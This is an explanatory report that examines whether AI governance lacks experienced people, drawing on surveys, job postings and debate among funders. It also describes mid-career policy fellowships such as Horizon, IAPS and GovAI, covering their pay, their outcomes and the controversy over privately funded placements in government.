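# The claimed shortage of experienced people in AI governance, and the mid-career policy fellowships

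## What the claim says and who makes it

AI governance is work on the laws, policies, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use advanced AI. Some funders and research organisations say the field has a senior talent gap, meaning that it is shorter of experienced people, such as policy professionals, managers and research supervisors, than of junior researchers. One response is the mid-career policy fellowship, a paid, fixed-term post or training programme that moves people with several years of professional experience into policy work. Most of the public evidence for the gap comes from interviews, job postings and forum posts.

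Much AI governance work happens in and around government. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the main American employers. White House offices advise the president on technology and influence how federal agencies buy and use AI. The Department of Commerce includes the national standards institute and the bureau that administers export controls on chips. Committee staff in Congress help write legislation, and state legislatures and governors' offices make their own policy. Contractors such as RAND do research for federal agencies, think tanks propose policies, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have policy teams.

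Experience counts for more in some of these jobs than in others. White House posts often go to people with long-standing relationships in government, and 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because reaching a senior one usually takes so long. But it also points out that decision makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff, so even fairly junior people can make a big difference.

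Policy research takes a long time to show results. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* warns that even when a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made any difference. It advises asking others in the field which areas have the most potential. Because beginners get so little feedback from the results of their work, they need it from a supervisor, which is one reason a lack of supervisors would matter.

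Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a philanthropic funder that has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014, for work ranging from malaria vaccines to housing. Its AI governance and policy team, led by Luke Muehlhauser, directed over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's 2026 job posting *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks). That makes the team one of the largest philanthropic funders of policy work on the most advanced AI. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research organisation with staff in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It published its first research agenda in 2018, when the field was just taking shape, and now also trains people to work in AI governance.

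### Three kinds of experienced people

"Senior" can mean at least three kinds of people in this discussion, and they lack different things.

A legislative aide with ten years in Congress knows how a bill moves, whom to call and when to compromise, but may not know how an AI system works or what the current proposals for regulating it are. Policy professionals who are new to AI mostly need teaching that fits around a demanding job. This need not take long, as GovAI's part-time course for graduate students and professionals runs for eight weeks. They may also need a reason to switch to AI, since people with their experience have other offers.

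A security engineer at a cloud company is in nearly the opposite position. The engineer understands the technology and has managed people and budgets, but does not know which agency does what and has no network in Washington or Brussels. Reading helps only so far, because people learn a lot of this on the job, as 80,000 Hours notes. The natural remedy for experienced people from other fields who are new to policy is a placement in a host organisation, meaning the government office, congressional office or think tank where a fellow works. A finance director or recruiter who joins a research nonprofit does not need such a placement, but does have to learn what the organisation is trying to achieve and why.

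There are also people who have worked in AI governance itself long enough to manage a team or supervise research. There cannot be many of them, because someone who entered the field when GovAI published its agenda has about eight years of experience, and most of today's staff presumably came later. A course or six-month placement cannot provide that experience. An organisation can promote and train its younger staff, try to keep its current managers, or hire a manager from outside the field and wait while they learn the subject. It can also recruit from another AI governance organisation, but that leaves the other organisation with a vacancy.

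The right remedy depends on which shortage a speaker means. A programme that placed fifty engineers in congressional offices would not help a think tank that has nobody to supervise its researchers. The think tank might need management training, which would not ease Congress's shortage of technical advice.

### What the organisations have said

*AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) describes twelve kinds of people whom Open Philanthropy hoped to draw into the field. Julian Hazell, who worked on the funder's AI governance team, wrote the post in December 2023 to attract applicants to a programme that pays for study and career changes. One of the twelve has "10+ years of professional experience", good management skills and an interest in moving into policy. Another is a policy professional with years in Washington and a strong record of changing policy, ideally with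 both parties. The others include a chip engineer, an information security specialist, a machine learning researcher, a lawyer, a treaty expert, a growth economist, and an academic who could found a research institution at a leading university.

Nearly everyone on the list already has a profession. The clearest exception is a strong writer suited to a career in journalism, who might be just starting out. Hazell does not rank the profiles or compare senior people with junior ones, so the list does not establish a preference for experience. He presents the post as an addendum to the programme's existing guidance and warns that it leaves out many promising candidates. The programme supported graduate study and unpaid internships, so the absence of students from the addendum is weak evidence of such a preference. Hazell drew partly on conversations with "numerous" AI governance experts, whom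 he neither names nor counts. *Some talent needs in AI governance*, which Sam Clarke published in the same year, also relied on interviews.

GovAI went further in the autumn of 2026. In a job posting titled *Talent Program Manager*, with a deadline of 4 October, it wrote, "Much of what the field needs most is experienced talent". Its examples are research supervisors, research managers, operations and communications leads, and policy advisors. According to GovAI, these people have particular skills but often lack context in AI governance and a clear route in. On that account, the people exist, and the difficulty is bringing them into the field. The person hired would design ways to do this, possibly starting with a trial programme for senior visitors.

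One sentence in a job advertisement is limited evidence of a shortage. An advertisement has to make the job sound important, and GovAI cites no survey or count of vacancies to support the claim. GovAI also trains people, so it has some interest in the idea that the field's problems are problems of talent. But it is well placed to know, because organisations across the field ask it to recommend candidates and its staff see which requests are hard to meet. Many people want to enter the field through GovAI. Its main fellowship accepts around 0.5% of applicants, which implies roughly 13,000 applications for each cohort of 60 to 70 people. That figure does not show how many applicants were good or already experienced, but it is consistent with GovAI having plenty of candidates and still not finding the ones it wants.

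80,000 Hours makes the firmest of the three statements, though about a wider field. Its guide to careers in management and operations, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, says the growth of these organisations is "already bottlenecked by a lack of senior management and operational leadership talent". A bottleneck here means the input that would help the field most if there were a little more of it now. The guide cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations reported the most trouble filling posts such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager.

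These organisations work on AI safety and AI security as well as governance, and many do technical research. 80,000 Hours does not give separate results for governance, and its finding does not cover government and congressional offices, where much governance work takes place. A think tank that wants a chief of staff may well face the same market as a technical laboratory that wants one, so the finding is somewhat relevant to governance, but it is much less relevant to whether the field lacks people who know how to pass a law.

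In the 80,000 Hours account, senior posts need not go to senior people. Hiring managers want management experience, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the cause, and rarely find all three in one applicant. 80,000 Hours says management experience alone is not enough, because a chief operating officer sometimes has to stand in for the leadership, and the aims of an organisation that fears human extinction within a decade do not follow ordinary business logic. These organisations also depend on a high degree of trust, and their overworked staff hesitate to spend time on training. Many have therefore promoted their own early-career employees. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would give up several years of management experience in a candidate to get someone who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. An employer with that preference is short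 of people with judgement and context, and would hire a young candidate who had both.

### A weak version and a strong version

The weak version of the claim is that AI governance needs more experienced people. This could be true even if the field needed more junior people just as badly. Hazell's twelve profiles and Coefficient Giving's 2026 posting support only this version. In the posting, the funder writes that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding", and its AI governance team is particularly interested in applicants who have worked in policy. But the round was open at four levels of seniority, and the team would consider anyone from early-career to very senior for its chief of staff.

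The strong version of the claim is that the field needs experienced people more than juniors, meaning that one more experienced person would currently add more than one more junior researcher. GovAI's phrase "needs most" comes close to this, though "much of" leaves room for other needs. 80,000 Hours supports the claim for senior management and operations posts. It says hiring managers in the two surveys identified these as "the most important bottleneck to growth". Elsewhere, its guide says the surveys showed which posts organisations most struggled to fill. That is a slightly different finding, since a post can be hard to fill without being the one that matters most.

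Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, made the plainest statement of the strong version of the claim in a forum comment. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) argued for more grantmakers, the people who find and assess projects for funders. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why charities did not just hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. Hazell answered that relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience, who can manage others and build teams are "much more of a bottleneck". He added that this was true throughout AI safety, though especially awkward in grantmaking.

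Muehlhauser, his former team leader, did not fully agree. Replying to Alexander as lukeprog (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he wrote that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and named four people his team had hired at that stage, including Hazell. But he added that the team can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers for them. Hazell then clarified that grantmakers do not have to be senior, and that he still thought senior people were scarcer, partly for the reason Muehlhauser had given.

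If Muehlhauser is right about management capacity, a new manager lets a team hire several juniors it would otherwise have to turn away. Experienced and junior staff then don't really compete for jobs, and there is good reason to look for the manager first. But this argument applies only to people who can manage. It gives no reason to prefer a veteran of Congress who would join as an adviser and supervise nobody. Hazell and 80,000 Hours were also writing about AI safety as a whole. Only GovAI has said something close to the strong version of the claim about AI governance in particular, and only it includes policy advisors among the people the field needs most.

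## The evidence for a shortage of experienced people

Public evidence about hiring in AI governance is scarce. In late April 2026 Weronika Zurek, then on a fellowship for people who want to build up the AI safety field, collected all the posts and documents published about the field's hiring needs over roughly three years. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek found "close to zero" public information about what governance and policy organisations need, and was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field.

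The review's most direct support for a senior talent gap in governance is newer data that point to a need for "experienced political operators" and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. But the data are unpublished, and Zurek does not say who collected them or how many employers they cover. Hazell, who has argued that senior people are the scarcer group, also gave feedback on the review, so it is not fully independent of his view.

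### What governance employers look for

*Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) is still the most detailed public account of what governance employers want. Clarke interviewed an unspecified "small number" of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people for policy development, which means working out which office should use which legal power to make which rule, and what could go wrong. Clarke thought few people could do this, because it takes both a sense of which policies are worth having and detailed knowledge of how a particular institution works. Experience in or near the institution was "very helpful, though not strictly necessary".

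Clarke did not rank these needs by seniority. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had recently hired a research manager for its AI governance team. Not having one had limited the team's growth, which fits the idea that a lack of managers holds back everyone else. Some interviewees said that junior researchers put too much effort into learning who does what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up, and too little into learning how policymaking works. If they were right, experienced people should fairly quickly be able to learn the context that GovAI says they lack. The interviews did not cover government employers, and they took place before much of the recent growth in government interest in AI.

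John Teichman of MATS Research, which pairs AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work. For governance jobs, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Teichman's report recommends mentorships, internships and placements in government settings. Interns can be early in their careers, so a shortage of people who have worked in government is not quite the same as a shortage of senior people.

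80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws the same distinction more sharply. It surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety, and policy experience was one of the hardest things for them to find in applicants, along with the skills of a great chief of staff. But for people trying to enter an AI policy role, "1–3 years is plenty", which is far less than the ten years in one of Hazell's profiles. The experience could include legal work, building relationships and even a lot of reading.

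This is the clearest public evidence against the strong version of the claim for policy jobs, though it has weaknesses. 80,000 Hours published the results in a newsletter that encouraged readers to apply for jobs, and didn't include the exact questions or say how many people gave each answer. Three years of experience may also be enough for a first policy job but too little for running a policy team.

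### What surveys of leaders found

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in AI safety came to the field through it. Many of the 19 called for more senior people with recognisable expertise. The survey asked which groups they would like to see more outreach to, allowing for how hard each group is to reach, which is close to asking where a little more effort would help most.

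The eleven respondents who did governance work were most enthusiastic about information security experts, followed by current policymakers. Graduate policy students tied for third with promising doctoral students in machine learning. The order mildly favours experienced people, but one or two different answers might have changed it. Justen and colleagues also caution that the respondents were people whom experienced staff at their organisation knew well. And someone can want more outreach to policymakers because they make policy, without thinking that AI governance organisations should hire them.

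Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* comes closest to putting a price on seniority. It covered 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, who rated how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, and government and policy expertise was also near the top. Respondents also estimated how much money would make their organisation indifferent to leaving a typical post unfilled. The average was about $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one.

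The median valuation of one more senior hire was four to five times that of one more junior hire. Senior people are worth more to employers in almost any field, which is why they earn more, so this gap better supports the strong version of the claim if it is larger than the gap in pay. Rethink Priorities thinks it likely that many of these organisations pay senior staff less than four to five times as much as junior staff. If so, they would gain by hiring more senior people, provided they could find them.

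The survey contains little evidence that senior candidates were harder to find. Respondents also estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. If good senior candidates were especially rare, this amount should usually be a larger share of the value of filling the post for senior posts than for junior ones. The average estimate was about $89,000 for a junior post and $455,000 for a senior one, roughly a third of the post's value in both cases.

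These sums are weak evidence. Participants had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two later said it felt rushed. Their valuations typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. The survey also covered effective altruism as a whole, including global health and farm animal welfare, so many of the jobs participants had in mind were unrelated to AI.

*AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, 2025) also cites a survey of 25 leaders. The survey's size and findings match those of the Rethink Priorities survey, so it is almost certainly the same one and should not count as further evidence. Clay argues that training programmes favour researchers over people suited to policy, advocacy or running organisations. This is a different problem from a shortage of experienced people, since a 23-year-old campaigner would help with it and a senior researcher would not.

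### Whether a lack of supervisors keeps juniors out

The evidence is better for a shortage of people who can supervise researchers, but most of it concerns technical research. According to MATS Research, many talented juniors are trying to enter the field, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality of mentoring falls. Technical organisations therefore hire people who need very little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. The exceptions were some larger organisations, which had room to grow but ran into internal limits on headcount.

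Teichman's interviewees also expected AI to make experience more valuable, because senior engineers notice bad design in AI-generated code that junior engineers often accept without question. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. These predictions may not apply to governance, where much of the work is meetings and relationships.

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on an earlier round of 31 interviews that MATS conducted in the winter and spring of 2024. It reports that technical organisations developed a strong need for managers as they approached about 20 staff. According to the paper, people with management skills were in good supply outside AI safety, but too few were moving into the field. Organisations that tried to hire them often succeeded, even when the recruits knew little about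 AI safety. This resembles GovAI's account, in which experienced people exist but lack a route in. It is harder to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' view that management experience is not enough without knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the cause.

The same limit could apply in governance. Suppose each supervisor at GovAI can take three fellows, which is not GovAI's own figure. A cohort of 65 would then need about 22 supervisors. If GovAI could find only 15, it would have room for 45 fellows, however many good applicants it had. Each additional supervisor would create three more places.

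Three fellows per supervisor may be too many. Each MATS cohort has more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors, or about two fellows per mentor, and at that ratio GovAI would need about 33 supervisors. At either ratio, a shortage of senior people can limit how many juniors get in. Whether it does in AI governance depends on whether supervisors or good applicants run out first.

GovAI receives roughly 13,000 applications for each cohort, but whether more supervisors would help depends on how many of the applicants are good enough. If 2% were, there would be 260 good candidates for 65 places, and more supervisors would help a great deal. At 0.5%, GovAI would already have room for all the good candidates.

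Some programmes may have more places than qualified applicants. Zurek identified roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work on catastrophic risks from AI, and guessed that the number of people completing them each year is in the mid-hundreds. Technical research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Most of the governance programmes had plenty of applications, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. This suggested to Zurek that they might have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements.

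If these programmes had supervisors for the empty places, more supervisors would not have helped. The programmes either had too few suitable applicants or failed to recognise them. It is quite possible that they failed to recognise them, because some fellowships in the field receive thousands of applications per cohort and their staff have very little time to read each one.

### Demand from government offices

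The public figures on demand from government offices are older. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised a fellowship to place people in executive branch offices, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. It expected nearly all finalists to find a host organisation, and cited the record of two similar programmes. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs fellowships for scientists, had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows in 2019, or about 3.3 offices per fellow.

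An office that wants one person can make offers to several, so seven offers per fellow may reflect fewer than seven vacancies per fellow. If ten fellows received seven offers each, as few as seven offices could have made all 70 offers. The AAAS figure avoids this problem because it counts interested offices, but expressing interest is a weaker commitment than making an offer.

Outside funding also makes these fellows much cheaper for an office than employees. In Open Philanthropy's programme, it or a partner organisation would pay the fellows, so the host mainly had to provide work and supervision. An office might welcome an expert on those terms but prefer to spend its own budget on someone who answers letters from voters. Another may badly need a technical adviser but be unable to afford one. The figures show that congressional offices wanted more fellows than these programmes could supply,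 but not how many they would have paid for. A better measure would be how many offices hired their fellow, or somebody similar, once the outside funding ended.

### Data that would test the claim

The anonymous *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. It classed 46% as explicitly senior by their titles and only 6% as accessible to people early in their careers. Eleven of the advertisements specified a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

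The number of vacancies on a single day depends on both how many jobs are opened and how long they take to fill, and a count can't separate the two. Suppose an organisation opens one junior and one senior post every month, and takes one month to fill the junior post and six months to fill the senior one. On a typical day it will have one junior vacancy and six senior ones, even though it hires equal numbers of both. The count would be the same for an organisation that opens one junior and six senior posts every month and fills each in a month.

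Records of how long posts take to fill, by seniority, would distinguish these cases. If the strong version of the claim is true, senior governance posts should stay open much longer than junior ones and attract fewer candidates the employer would hire. Senior posts probably take longer to fill in most fields, so a fair test would compare senior AI governance posts with similar posts at think tanks that do not work on AI. It would also have to account for requirements on location, citizenship and security clearance, which Zurek notes narrow the pool for many governance jobs. These requirements can make junior posts hard to fill too.

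Some of this information may already exist. 80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of employers, and says that about half of the people hired for those posts were never in its database. It could publish, without naming the employers, how long its searches took, how many acceptable candidates each one found, and how many searches ended without a hire. GovAI may have similar records from recommending candidates.

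To test the argument about supervision, researchers would need to follow organisations after they hire a manager. If a lack of managers limits growth, an organisation that finds one should take on more juniors over the next year than a similar organisation that is still looking. Fellowship programmes could help by reporting whether places stayed empty because they had too few supervisors or too few applicants they wanted.

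## How the fellowships and hiring programmes for experienced people work

The fellowship that Open Philanthropy advertised in 2021 had three stages: training, matching and a funded placement in Washington. It covered biotechnology as well as AI. Fellows going to think tanks or the executive branch would train for about seven hours a week over eight weeks and spend one weekend in Washington. They would then have two months to find a host organisation. Open Philanthropy would introduce them to hiring managers and coach them for interviews, but anyone who found no host would have to leave the programme. Placements would last 12 months, with a possible second year.

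This order suits people who already have careers, because they can wait for an offer before they resign. The congressional track was riskier because its fellows had to move to Washington for three weeks of full-time training before any office had agreed to take them. They were paid during the training, and the partner organisation that helped run it had so far placed everyone who went through it.

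The programme asked mid-career applicants for "several years" of experience. Academic research counted towards this for think tank posts, so someone who had just finished a doctorate might have qualified. A separate six-month track took recent graduates. Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to have no policy experience. It was looking for people who knew AI or biosecurity, and it would teach them how government works.

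Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, described its origins in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). In 2019 he was helping to recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Many people who knew AI well had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. Hiring policy people and teaching them the basics of AI was often easier. Zwetsloot wanted to send the technologists somewhere to learn about policy, but found few programmes. He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and put almost $3 million into its 2022 class. After one round he turned it into an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which still uses the same three stages.

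### The programmes on offer in 2026

Horizon has added a senior level to its 2027 fellowship. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, a copy of Horizon's call for applications, says senior fellows typically have at least 12 years of full-time experience, including extensive leadership. They will lead areas of work or advise senior decision makers. They do not need policy experience, so someone who has spent a whole career in cloud security can apply. The process is slow, and most fellows who applied by the end of August 2026 will start in an office in the summer of 2027.

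Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is for people who can start almost immediately. It places US citizens in executive branch offices that work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) reproduces the call, which closed in July. Horizon wanted people who would be useful "from day one" and encouraged former government staff to apply. A security clearance helps, since some offices require one. Horizon expected most applicants to fit the ordinary track rather than the senior one. The ordinary track typically asks for two to six or more years of experience.

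The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a shorter programme. According to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, up to 45 fellows will spend two weeks together in Washington, then ten weeks working on a project with a mentor from Washington, London or home. They can do research or choose an applied track, which IAPS recommends to people from government, operations, events or grantmaking who want to turn their existing skills into policy experience.

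IAPS does not say how many years of experience a senior fellow needs, but its previous choices give some idea. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior. Nine of the ten have had careers in government, politics, the armed forces or international organisations, including a former senior US Army official and a British diplomat. The tenth is a professor of public administration. The ordinary fellows include undergraduates and someone with six years in the British government. IAPS's senior fellows are therefore mostly policy specialists who want to work on AI, whereas Horizon built its main fellowship to bring people with technical knowledge into policy.

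GovAI's three-month fellowship in London also has an applied track. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who work with policymakers as some of the most sought-after in the field. GovAI's later posting lists nearly the same jobs as examples of "experienced talent". But the track requires no minimum years of experience, and parts of the process seem better suited to recent graduates, such as the 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning that applicants take after passing the first screening. Senior people who cannot manage the usual terms can write to GovAI, which sometimes adjusts the terms for exceptional candidates.

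GovAI's part-time course on US policy requires less commitment and draws people from fields such as national security, law and economics. The senior visitor programme is still only an idea. GovAI wants any trial to be cheap and to test whether the programme moves people into the field better than the alternatives.

| Programme | Typical experience | Pay | Length or start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, fellow | 3+ years or a PhD | $130,000 a year | 12 months, renewable |
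| Horizon Fellowship, senior fellow | 12+ years | $190,000+ a year | 12 months, renewable |
| AI Rapid Response, fellow | 2–6+ years | $170,000–$200,000+ a year | As soon as possible |
| AI Rapid Response, senior fellow | 10–15+ years | From $250,000 a year | As soon as possible |
| IAPS, fellow | No stated minimum | $18,000 in total | 3 months |
| IAPS, senior fellow | No stated minimum | $24,000 in total | 3 months |
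| GovAI, applied track | No stated minimum | £12,000 in total | 3 months |

### What a mid-career professional gives up

The IAPS senior stipend is equivalent to $96,000 a year, about half of Horizon's minimum salary for senior fellows. Someone who resigns from a $190,000 job to join IAPS gives up $47,500 in salary over three months and receives $24,000, a loss of $23,500. If they then spend three months without pay while they look for a job, the loss grows to about $71,000. Some will have a shorter gap, because more than half of the last cohort extended their fellowships by between four and 12 weeks. IAPS pays another $3,000 to fellows who work from its Washington or London office.

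GovAI's fellowship pays £12,000, equivalent to £48,000 a year. GovAI is also offering £83,000 to £105,000 for a manager who will find ways to bring experienced people into the field. An experienced programme manager who could get that kind of job directly has little financial reason to do the fellowship first. The fellowship makes more sense for someone who is on sabbatical or cannot get an interview without a connection to the field.

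The same person earning $190,000 would lose no pay in the first year at Horizon, but might have to find another job afterwards. An engineer earning $300,000 would give up $110,000 a year as a senior fellow on the minimum salary, or $50,000 in the senior track of Rapid Response.

Horizon has deliberately kept some of its pay low. In 2023, when most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that higher pay might attract people who would not work for a government salary afterwards. Rapid Response seems to reflect a different judgement. A fellow paid $250,000 may well have to take a pay cut to stay at the host office, but the office gets an expert when it urgently needs one.

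Horizon also gives grants to people who are changing careers. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* describes a nine-month, part-time programme with mentors, training and introductions to employers. Participants can request up to $100,000 to help them, for example, take a low-paid policy job, do a course or move to Washington. One of Horizon's examples is a mid-career professional who needs support for a transition of three to 12 months. A grant near the maximum could cover the $71,000 loss in the IAPS example. But Horizon has discretion over each request, and the programme is also open to students, who may need only a few months of internship funding.

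Coefficient Giving offers permanent jobs instead. *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, a posting that closed in January 2026, advertised jobs funding public communication about AI. One level required five to ten years of experience and paid about $194,000, and the other required more than ten years and paid about $215,000. Coefficient Giving expected many of the best candidates to come from communications, advocacy or campaigns and to be new to philanthropy. It preferred, but did not require, some familiarity with AI.

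Coefficient Giving's next round of hiring, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, was broader, advertising grantmaking jobs at $189,000 to $280,000 for anyone from early-career to very senior. This time it looked for people who already knew the AI policy scene in Washington. Recruiting a think tank's policy director mostly moves an experienced person within the field, rather than adding one as recruiting a campaign manager from outside would. The new grantmakers might still make up for this, since part of their job is to find founders for new organisations.

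### Whether the senior talent gap motivated them

Only GovAI says it is designing a new programme because of a general need for experienced people, and it has not yet built that programme. The other organisations give different reasons.

The 2021 fellowship came two years before Hazell's list of profiles and five years before GovAI's statement, so neither can have prompted it. Open Philanthropy may already have believed something similar, but the reasons it gave were that US policy would shape AI and biotechnology, and that fellowships are a good way for people to gain experience and find out whether policy work suits them. Zwetsloot wanted to get technical knowledge into government, and his account of hiring in 2019 suggests that policy people were easier to recruit than technologists who could do policy work.

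Rapid Response is a response to a shortage of expertise rather than seniority. The cause given in the call that Ogar reproduces is "a shortage of government staff with domain expertise" in AI, cybersecurity and related fields. Someone with three years in cybersecurity could help with that, and Horizon designed the ordinary track for such people. The senior track and the new level of Horizon's main fellowship show that it also sees a use for seniority. The call describes what senior people at the new level will do but does not give Horizon's reason for adding it, which may be that host organisations asked for senior people or that senior people kept asking to apply.

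IAPS says that dealing with the most advanced AI will require strong policy talent, but doesn't say how senior. It accepts people with no policy experience, and most of its 2026 fellows were not senior. Coefficient Giving asked for experience more directly in its communications posting, which had no junior level, but its reason was that the field needed more capacity in communications, which is a shortage in one profession. These programmes are only weak evidence for the strong version of the claim, because most of them would make sense even if junior and senior people were equally scarce.

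### What happens to the fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has published the clearest results. Over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, according to the call that Binghamton University reposted, and nearly 100% of its fellows find a host organisation. A year earlier, Horizon put the alumni figure at 100%, but that included people who went on to graduate programmes, so the apparent fall may come from a change in what Horizon counted.

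The matching rate shows demand for fellows whose salaries Horizon pays. It leaves out applicants Horizon rejected, and Horizon presumably rejects people it does not expect to place.

Neither figure measures the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. Suppose 92 of 100 alumni work in policy. The fellowship moved 22 people into policy if 70 of those 92 would have got there anyway, and 72 if only 20 would have, but the published figure would be the same either way.

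Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, comes closest to providing evidence on this question. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. This is encouraging, but people who enjoyed a fellowship and owe their job to it may overestimate its influence. Founders Pledge did not report any interviews with rejected applicants, and thought it "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on fellows' careers. Horizon could get a better answer by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of them were working in policy two years later, the fellowship probably made less difference than its alumni think.

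There are no separate results for senior people. The first senior fellows in Horizon's main programme will start in 2027, and its published figure for alumni combines recent graduates with people who have many years of experience. The effect could be smaller for senior people, because someone with 15 years of experience may have the contacts to get a policy job without a programme. It could also be larger, because someone with a mortgage and a good salary may never try to move into policy unless a programme makes it affordable.

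Many senior fellows at IAPS already had jobs in policy, so getting one afterwards would not be much of a result. Even a job in AI policy would not always be a change, since one of the 2026 senior fellows was already working on national security at the UK AI Security Institute. It would be more useful to know how many fellows started to work mainly on AI, and how many were managing or supervising others. IAPS says its alumni have found jobs at RAND and other think tanks, in government and in industry, but doesn't say what share of them did.

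### The dispute over privately funded placements

Fellows cost their host offices little because a private organisation pays them, and critics object to this private funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings in Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term risks instead of rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

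Accusations of a conflict of interest have continued. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Good Ventures, a foundation run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The couple also back Open Philanthropy, which committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Two Horizon fellows worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips.

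Horizon told the newspaper that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". It says it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. According to Zwetsloot, it also refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that donors tell fellows what to do, and neither article has evidence that donors did so. One of the fellows who studied export controls was at the bureau that administers them, which needs people to do that work. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether its fellow had worked on the bill. The Washington Examiner also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that some fellows had publicly criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI.

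A donor can influence policy without giving instructions. Horizon's donors pay for experts in AI and biotechnology to work, at no cost to the office, in places that might otherwise have hired someone to work on housing or labour law. If the office then does more on AI, the donors' money has changed its agenda, even though the office directed all of the fellow's work. This matters more with senior fellows, because someone who leads an area of work and advises the people in charge has more say over what the office does than a junior researcher.

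The arrangement is legal. Both Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who advised the Biden White House on AI, defended his appointment in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He said that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts.

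Political support for such placements could still weaken. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Horizon's early funding came from donors linked to the movement, and Rapid Response depends on the administration's offices to take its fellows.

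Zwetsloot says government needs its own experts, and does not see fellowships as a permanent solution. If an office hires a former fellow on its own budget, the donor no longer pays for the work. Horizon counts such a hire as a success, while the Washington Examiner presents it as a way for Horizon's influence to outlast the fellowship.

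## Competing accounts of what holds the field back

Some critics think organisations in AI governance and AI safety have struggled to hire experienced people even though plenty want to join, and they blame the employers. Others think the field has a more serious problem, such as too little advocacy, too little interest from politicians, or too little technical knowledge in government.

### Employers who turn experienced people away

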